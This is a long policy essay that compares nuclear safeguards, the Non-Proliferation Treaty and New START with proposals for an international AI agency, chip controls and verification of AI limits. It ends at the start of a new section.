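Accounting for declared material does not reveal a secret programme. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors and fuel and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been visiting for years.

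The IAEA responded by putting more effort, from 1993, into checking whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access.

In North Korea, inspectors did find the problem. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, but the agency's laboratory results suggested a larger amount. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and in 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States delayed the crisis for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had warned of the problem 13 years before the test, but other governments did not find a way to stop the programme.

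Safeguards agreements were in force in 191 states by June 2025, according to the IAEA, but the agency is more confident about some states than others. In its results for 2024, it could say of 92 states only that their declared material was still in peaceful use. It had not finished looking for undeclared material in 61 of them, and the other 31 had no Additional Protocol in force. Three more treaty members had not yet brought a full safeguards agreement into force, so the agency could conclude nothing about them.

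### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most serious test of safeguards today. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three sites, which the agency linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

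Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*). That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In June the agency admitted that it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep the inspectors out.

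Iran also has a grievance, because the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites again after war broke out in February 2026 and the IAEA has never condemned the attacks. In Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an Iranian deputy foreign minister accuses the agency of turning a technical report into a political tool.

Safeguards provided a good estimate of Iran's uranium until the day of the attack, but inspectors cannot track material without access to it. Other governments may also conclude that what they show inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. An AI agency that kept a register of data centres would raise the same worry, especially if rivals were already threatening each other's AI projects.

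### Few nuclear states, and a failed conference

Despite these failures, few countries have built the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before its first test. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

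It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. But Röhrlich notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and they were too pessimistic. People who now say the same about AI could be making a similar mistake, although AI is much easier to copy.

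The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

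"Disastrous" may be too strong, since members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference and their obligations have not changed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But members could not agree even on an eight-page text about a treaty they all support, which suggests that a new treaty on AI would be hard to negotiate.

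### Calls for an IAEA for AI

OpenAI's Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Later that month he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how companies released them. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

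António Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency in June 2023 and said that member states would have to create it. So far they have been more cautious. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments, neither of which has inspectors.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA. According to Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz in AI Frontiers, an interviewer asked Hassabis about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, whose work on the bomb later haunted him. In response, Hassabis called for an international institution to govern AI.

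The agency that Altman and his colleagues described would do more than the IAEA does. The IAEA looks for missing and undeclared nuclear material, publishes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology, but it does not license reactors or decide which ones may operate. An agency that tested AI models and restricted their release would combine the IAEA's work with that of a national safety regulator.

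The AI agency would also have to focus on different countries than the IAEA does. The IAEA is strictest with states that have no nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which civil sites to offer for inspection. Most of the danger from frontier models would arise in the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States and China. If those countries could choose which sites to offer, inspectors would spend most of their time in countries without frontier models. To be useful, the agency would need powers over the leading countries that the IAEA has never had over the nuclear-weapon states.

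Other countries would want something in return for accepting controls. Kamel proposes a grand bargain for AI that combines limits on computing power and exports with transparency and a plan for sharing the benefits. Kamel argues that clubs of supplier countries would not work without such a bargain. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz summarises, is similar. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members.

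This trade could be harder to arrange than the nuclear one. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without learning how to make a bomb. Access to a very capable AI model is worth more to the recipient, but it may provide dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

### Chips as the new uranium

One argument for treating chips like fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require, is that nuclear weapons and advanced AI models both need finite physical inputs that few actors can obtain in quantity. Klyman and Piliero accept this point, though they otherwise criticize the nuclear analogy. They put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds.

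Inspectors can count AI chips, unlike the ideas and code behind a model. The chip industry is also very concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A few governments could therefore require these companies to report every large sale, refuse buyers who reject inspection, and give an agency a list of the chips' owners.

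An important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a frontier model has to be trained only once. Training takes a huge number of chips, but anyone who then obtains the weights can run copies on far fewer, so controls on chips work best before training is finished.

### The objections, and what late 2026 adds

Kahn and Horowitz think the nuclear model is wrong for AI. They argue that the IAEA is part of what is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input outsiders cannot get any other way, and that AI has no such input.

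Their evidence includes reports that large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China despite American export controls. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes how Pakistani enrichment technology reached North Korea and Iran illicitly, and few would conclude from this that nuclear export controls were useless. A smuggler supplying a frontier training run would have to move tens of thousands of chips or more, while the plutonium for a bomb weighs a few kilograms. Smuggling is a bigger problem if the dangerous models are small, because they need fewer chips.

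Kahn and Horowitz also expect the concentration of the chip industry to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They are still far behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

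That compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese chips are already good enough for some serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek says that Huawei chips handle a substantial part of the live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in December 2026. A chip agency without China's cooperation would miss a supply that is small today but likely to grow. Export controls give China a reason to build that supply faster, which is why Kahn and Horowitz think the controls delay the spread of a technology rather than prevent it.

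The falling cost of developing AI is a harder problem for a chip agency. The IAEA's thresholds for nuclear material can stay fixed because the physics of a bomb does not change. Moore quotes a specialist who traces the uranium thresholds back to the agency's first glossary, in 1980. Kamel argues that a "significant quantity" of compute would keep changing as algorithms improve.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures measure the cost of running a model and do not show that training costs fell equally fast. They do mean that someone with a modest budget can use an ability that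 was expensive a year earlier.

The greatest difficulty is that people can copy model weights. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove its safety guardrails by training it on additional data. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, nobody can recall it or put it under seal, as inspectors can with a container of plutonium.

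Open-weight models are also close behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The true gap may be larger, because benchmarks can miss weaknesses and companies have stronger unreleased models. But if the best closed models gained a dangerous ability today, people could probably download an open-weight model with the same ability within a year, unless someone prevented its release.

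An agency could try to do that, since a near-frontier open-weight model also takes a large training run, and the company behind it is usually easy to identify. Inspectors could test the model before the company published the weights, and refuse permission if it was too dangerous. This would require China's agreement above all, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would also require good security, because a thief who copied the weights could publish them without an inspection.

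These numbers support Kahn and Horowitz on how quickly AI spreads, but they do not show that an agency would be pointless. Nuclear safeguards also work by giving warning, and that warning can be short, since inspectors aim to detect a diversion of plutonium within one to three months. But each inspection that finds the plutonium still in place gives governments another month, whereas the delay for an AI model ends once it is public. Governments would have to use that delay to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model could exploit.

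Kahn and Horowitz's other main objection is that AI has many civil uses. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries can accept tight controls on it without much harm to their economies. AI is a general-purpose technology, so overly broad controls would do far more economic harm. A high threshold for inspection would leave most businesses alone, but if falling costs forced the agency to keep lowering it, inspections would reach more and more ordinary users.

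### A line that states had to negotiate

Critics of the analogy often say that nuclear technology has a clear boundary between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. Klyman and Piliero describe bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium reprocessing as steps with no peaceful purpose. Röhrlich replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the boundary lay. In her account, the thresholds came from long political, legal and technical negotiations, not from technology alone.

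Uranium enrichment supports her argument. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's own enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and the IAEA's category of highly enriched uranium begins at 20 per cent. Peaceful uranium does not suddenly become a weapon at any of these levels, and the same kind of plant can enrich uranium to all of them.

Some military uses of nuclear material are legal. A non-nuclear-weapon state may take uranium out of safeguards to power a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to use the material in a bomb. Some countries also reprocess plutonium to make fuel for power stations. The distinction Klyman and Piliero draw is therefore less clear than they suggest.

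The nuclear precedent suggests that governments could negotiate a limit for AI, even a somewhat arbitrary one, but it is less encouraging about enforcement. Once diplomats had settled on a limit of 3.67 per cent for uranium enrichment, a laboratory could measure whether a sample was above it. With AI, inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder for them to check what the chips are used for, and a safety test can miss an ability that a model has.

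Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on existing bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. This is more realistic for most uses of AI, and countries could start without settling who may own which chips. But countries follow aviation standards largely so that their aircraft can land abroad. A government that hoped to gain a military advantage from a dangerous model would have no such reason to comply, and a standards body without inspectors might not detect the violation.

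## New START: limits, inspections, suspension and expiry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts no cap on the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. New START, a treaty between only the United States and Russia, capped both countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Inspectors from each side counted warheads at the other's missile bases for nine years, until inspections stopped in 2020. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but in early December nobody was negotiating limits.

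### The treaties that came before

Washington and Moscow first limited their strategic weapons in 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). A second SALT treaty followed, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate did not ratify it. After the INF Treaty of 1987, START I brought the first deep cuts in strategic weapons in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, down from more than 10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 lowered the ceiling to between 1,700 and 2,200 but let each country decide what to count. START I expired in December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011.

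### Three limits and a counting rule

Each country had seven years, until 5 February 2018, to get within three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers in all, meaning missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

A missile counted as deployed if it was in a working launcher. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent "breakout", a rapid expansion in which a country fills empty silos and tubes with missiles from storage. Each country could choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers within the limits.

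START I assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads. If a type had been tested with ten warheads, every missile of that type usually counted as ten. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but still counted each bomber equipped for nuclear weapons as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The American declaration of September 2016 shows how this worked:

| Deployed weapons | Number | Warheads counted |
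|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 416 | 416 |
| Submarine missiles | 209 | 895 |
| Heavy bombers (10 B-2s and 46 B-52s) | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 681 | 1,367 |

The United States declared a total of 1,367 warheads without a breakdown by delivery system. Each land-based missile carried one warhead and each bomber counted as one, so subtracting these leaves 895 for the submarines, or a little over four per missile. Some American bombers can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. If each of the 56 bombers had been loaded with 16 weapons, the true number of deployed warheads would have been 1,311 + 896 = 2,207, but the treaty total would still have been 1,367, well inside the limit.

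Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside would have found none. The negotiators needed some number, so they agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. Supporters of the rule also argued that bombers are less dangerous in a crisis than missiles, because they take hours to arrive and their commanders can call them back.

The treaty also left out warheads in storage, shorter-range nuclear weapons, missile defences and every other country's arsenal. These gaps mattered little in 2010, but American officials later gave several of them as reasons to let the treaty expire.

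### Whether the limits changed anything

Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011, so it was already under the limit when the treaty took effect. Some critics in Washington concluded that only the United States had made concessions, and that Russia would have shrunk its ageing forces anyway.

The later figures count against them, at least in part. Russia brought in new missiles with several warheads each, and its warhead total rose to 1,796 in September 2016, then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. Russia was retiring old missiles throughout those years, but the size of this late drop suggests that the deadline had some influence on the timing. The American total fell more steadily, from 1,800 in 2011 to 1,393 in September 2017.

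### How each side checked the other

Each country relied first on its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. These can count silos, submarines and bombers from outside the other country, but they are much less good at showing how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore added several other checks:

1. **Data exchange.** Twice a year each side declared how many missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads it had, where they were, and how many warheads were at each missile and submarine base.
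2. **Unique identifiers.** Every missile and bomber had its own number in a shared database, usually the serial number from the factory. A missile at a base where the database did not list it was a violation.
3. **Notifications.** Each side told the other when it moved a weapon, changed its status or destroyed it. The U.S. State Department listed 43 types of notification. One of them gave at least 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory.
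4. **Inspections.** Each side could make up to 18 visits a year at short notice. Ten of these, called Type One, were to bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were to places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges.
5. **The Bilateral Consultative Commission.** Officials from both countries normally met twice a year to settle disputes and agree on technical details, such as which measuring devices inspectors could bring.

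At the start of a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles themselves. These are the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the cones to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

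The two countries also exchanged flight data from one missile test a year and showed each other new types of weapon. In November 2019 Russia exhibited Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle.

The checks worked best in combination. To hide an extra missile, a country would have had to keep it out of satellites' view, leave it out of the database, move it without notifying the other side and keep it away from any site during an inspection.

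Extra warheads on a declared missile were easier to hide, because finding them depended on which missiles the inspectors happened to pick. If one deployed missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

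So the inspections were likely to expose widespread cheating within a year or two, but could easily miss a handful of extra warheads. The Obama administration thought this was good enough. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told the Senate in 2010 that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", since the United States could respond by adding many warheads of its own.

### What the two sides carried out

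Each country used all 18 of its annual inspections in each of the first nine years and made two more in early 2020, for a combined total of 328. By April 2022 they had sent each other 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Inspections and commission meetings continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Both sides had complaints. The United States had met its limits partly by altering submarine tubes and B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. Russia also wrote to the US Congress about this, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* describes as unprecedented. But the treaty did not require the changes to be irreversible. A country had to demonstrate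 its method if asked, and the other country had no right to reject the method.

American critics objected that New START's checks were weaker than those of START I, which had let the United States keep monitors permanently outside the Votkinsk factory where Russia assembled mobile missiles. Supporters replied that Russia now built fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and that without New START there would be no inspections. The State Department still certified that Russia was complying in its report covering 2020.

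### From a pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic. They never resumed.

The treaty itself nearly ended less than a year later. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, and the two presidents could extend it once, by up to five years. Donald Trump's first administration wanted a wider agreement that included China. In late 2020 it offered Russia a short extension in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused the offer. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed to the full five years, and the two governments completed the extension two days before the treaty would have expired. One of Biden's officials argued that the treaty "makes even more sense when the relationship with Russia is adversarial".

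After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off separate talks on strategic stability. Both sides were still sending the treaty's routine notifications that spring. In August, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On 31 January 2023, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections. This was its first such accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

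Vladimir Putin announced the suspension three weeks later, on 21 February 2023. Russian officials cited what they called Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). To resume participation, Russia wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and it wanted Britain and France to join future arms control talks. The Doomsday Clock had moved to 90 seconds to midnight four weeks before the suspension, although some accounts list the suspension among the reasons for that move.

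Inspections had already stopped almost three years earlier, so the main new losses were the data exchanges and notifications. Russia stopped both on 28 February, the day it formally notified Washington of the suspension. The State Department replied that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. The United States then began withholding its own data in March and its notifications on 1 June. It also stopped sharing data from missile tests and suspended Russian inspections, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Later in 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered talks on a successor treaty without preconditions. Russia reportedly declined that December.

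### The limits without the inspections

Russia said repeatedly that it would stay within the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer check this properly. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department judged with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It thought Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over at times. The department could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not conclude that the violations threatened American national security.

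The Federation of American Scientists points out that this assessment came from national technical means alone. American intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach without inspecting sites in Russia, but could not be certain about a small one. Inspections would have reduced that uncertainty without removing it, as the State Department acknowledged. Expecting inspections also gives a country a reason to make honest declarations.

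Satellite monitoring probably worked as well as it did in 2024 partly because of what inspectors had learned earlier. After nine years of visits and twelve of data exchanges, American analysts knew which missiles were at which base and roughly how many warheads they carried. That knowledge becomes more outdated every year, and faster as Russia replaces its missiles.

### The end of the treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), the treaty could not be extended a second time, so this would have been an informal promise, which might not have needed the Senate's approval.

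Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal understanding to observe the limits for six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not, and neither president had approved a deal. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. He called New START a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *BGOV OnPoint*).

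Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. The United States had made no such promise, but Lavrov thought it was in no hurry to exceed the limits.

Either country could add warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many:

| | United States | Russia |
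|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads, some of which would take years | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | Realistically 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

If the United States and Russia added as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely. Filling every submarine missile would leave a president with fewer options for a small strike, and keeping live weapons on bombers would make accidents and terrorist attacks more dangerous. It expects gradual increases instead, driven by each side's fear of what the other might be doing. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a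 race to add warheads if the United States started one.

### The case against a two-country treaty

The Trump administration's main argument is that a treaty with Russia alone no longer covers the weapons that threaten the United States. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, made this argument in Geneva the day after the treaty expired. New START did not count short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. Russia has many more of these than the United States, which DiNanno called an "intolerable disadvantage". Russia was also developing new kinds of strategic weapon, and China's stockpile was growing very fast. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) quotes Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, as saying that the treaty came from "a bygone era".

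Two rivals can both accept equal numbers of weapons, but equal numbers among three would leave each country facing twice as many weapons as it has. The three also couldn't each match the other two combined. The first would need at least as many weapons as the second and third together, and the second at least as many as the first and third together, which is possible only if the third has none. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that nobody is likely to rebuild the old treaty system in a world of three nuclear "peers".

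But China's stockpile is still only about a sixth the size of the American one. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno that China would not join negotiations "at this stage" because the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. Insisting on China's participation, a demand that had already failed in 2020, therefore meant having no limits in the meantime.

A one-year freeze would have delayed some American plans. Congress had provided $62 million for work starting in March 2026 to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The limits would have ruled out that work and restricted how many warheads the navy could add to its submarine missiles. But the Federation of American Scientists expects adding the warheads to take many months and reopening the tubes to take several months or even years, so a freeze would have delayed both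 without preventing either. Opponents of a freeze could argue that Russia would have gained respectability from a promise nobody could inspect. Shen urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer. The Federation also thinks that larger American and Russian arsenals would make it even harder to change China's mind about limits.

Trump did not always insist on including China. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, but his officials later proposed talks among several countries.

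### Contacts during 2026

Russian officials played down the chance of new talks for the rest of the year. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow had noticed signals from Washington, but that there was no dialogue and the United States would first have to change its policy towards Russia, the government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Рябков* (2026). In October he still saw no basis for resuming dialogue, the state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Рябков* (2026).

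The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had their own forum, the P5 process, since 2010. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes the meeting as a discussion of each country's nuclear doctrine. None of the five governments has publicly disclosed the outcome.

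American and Chinese officials also held quiet talks, partly about an American accusation that China secretly carried out a small nuclear explosion, equivalent to ten tons of explosive, in June 2020. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied the report. On 8 October an American official repeated the accusation at a public event at the UN, in a presentation that several diplomats found confrontational.

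### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, in southern China, the first summit of its kind. Their joint statement is short enough to summarise completely. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has an introduction and four points:

- **Introduction.** The leaders committed themselves to maintaining strategic stability and international security.
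- **United Nations.** They committed themselves to reforming the UN, without naming any reform.
- **Fuel.** Their countries plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
- **Courts.** They stressed the immunity of state officials and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- **Nuclear weapons.** They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

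The declaration's only new nuclear commitment is to hold talks, and the leaders did not agree to limit, freeze or inspect anything. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has "no date, venue, or agenda". Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The text does not mention AI, although Trump said he and Xi had agreed that it was good to have guardrails for it.

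The promised dialogue is also about risk reduction, which is a looser idea than arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) uses the term for measures such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which aim to prevent an accidental or inadvertent war. These measures can be useful without changing the number of weapons.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, notes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the 2022 statement went further, because it expressed a wish for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. He calls the new declaration useful but "woefully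 insufficient", and points out that the three countries already have a dialogue in the P5 process.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a modest success would be for the leaders to commit to talks among their experts and give them clear instructions to begin. The declaration contains the commitment, but the leaders published no instructions.

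*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports two remarks in Shenzhen that were more interesting than the declaration. In a statement released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He called cuts on that scale "a hard thing". Trump may have been describing a real offer or just something said in passing. Giving up 2,000 weapons would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, nearly three times as many as China has now.

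Officials have since lowered expectations. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. But he said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, according to *Ушаков* (2026) on the Russian news site Life.ru. Kimball wrote in the December issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.

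### Two readings of the record

People who favour international limits on AI can find encouragement in New START. The United States and Russia aimed thousands of warheads at each other, yet they let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret bases 328 times. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline, and inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit New START and earlier treaties with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles since the Cold War.

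Sceptics can point to the way New START ended. Russia stopped allowing inspections, then stopped sharing data and sending notifications, and the United States could not make it resume. In 2010 Russia had warned that it might leave the treaty if American missile defences grew too strong, but it suspended the treaty over Ukraine, a dispute that was not about nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the two governments had usually tried to keep arms control separate from their other disputes. Ryabkov has rejected that approach, and China suspended its own nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee argued that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

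A treaty that works only while both sides want it can still be worth having. The history supports the sceptics on enforcement, but New START provided 15 years of limits and nine of inspections. It also gave both countries a reason to keep the limits even after the inspections had ended, because they had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the limits would hold. Because the text already existed, Biden and Putin could extend it within two weeks in 2021, when relations were far too poor to negotiate a new treaty.

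The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, during a brief improvement in relations, and have not managed to negotiate a successor since the invasion of Ukraine. Governments that want an agreement on AI may have to conclude it in a similarly brief period of good relations and make it easy to renew when relations get worse. Keeping data exchanges running during a dispute would also help, since both sides lost information when Russia and then the United States stopped them.

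New START is a weaker precedent for an agreement between countries of very unequal strength. The United States and Russia began with fairly similar numbers of deployed warheads, and neither could expect a few dozen more to give it a decisive advantage. Small violations were therefore tolerable, as the State Department's mild conclusion about 2024 shows. An AI treaty would probably have to cope with a larger gap between the parties and governments that believe a short lead could be decisive.

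An AI treaty modeled on New START would need China as the United States' partner instead of Russia, because the United States and China lead in AI. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal or let American inspectors count its warheads. The two countries last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to meet again because the United States was sending weapons to Taiwan.

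## Whether limits on AI could be verified like limits on missiles

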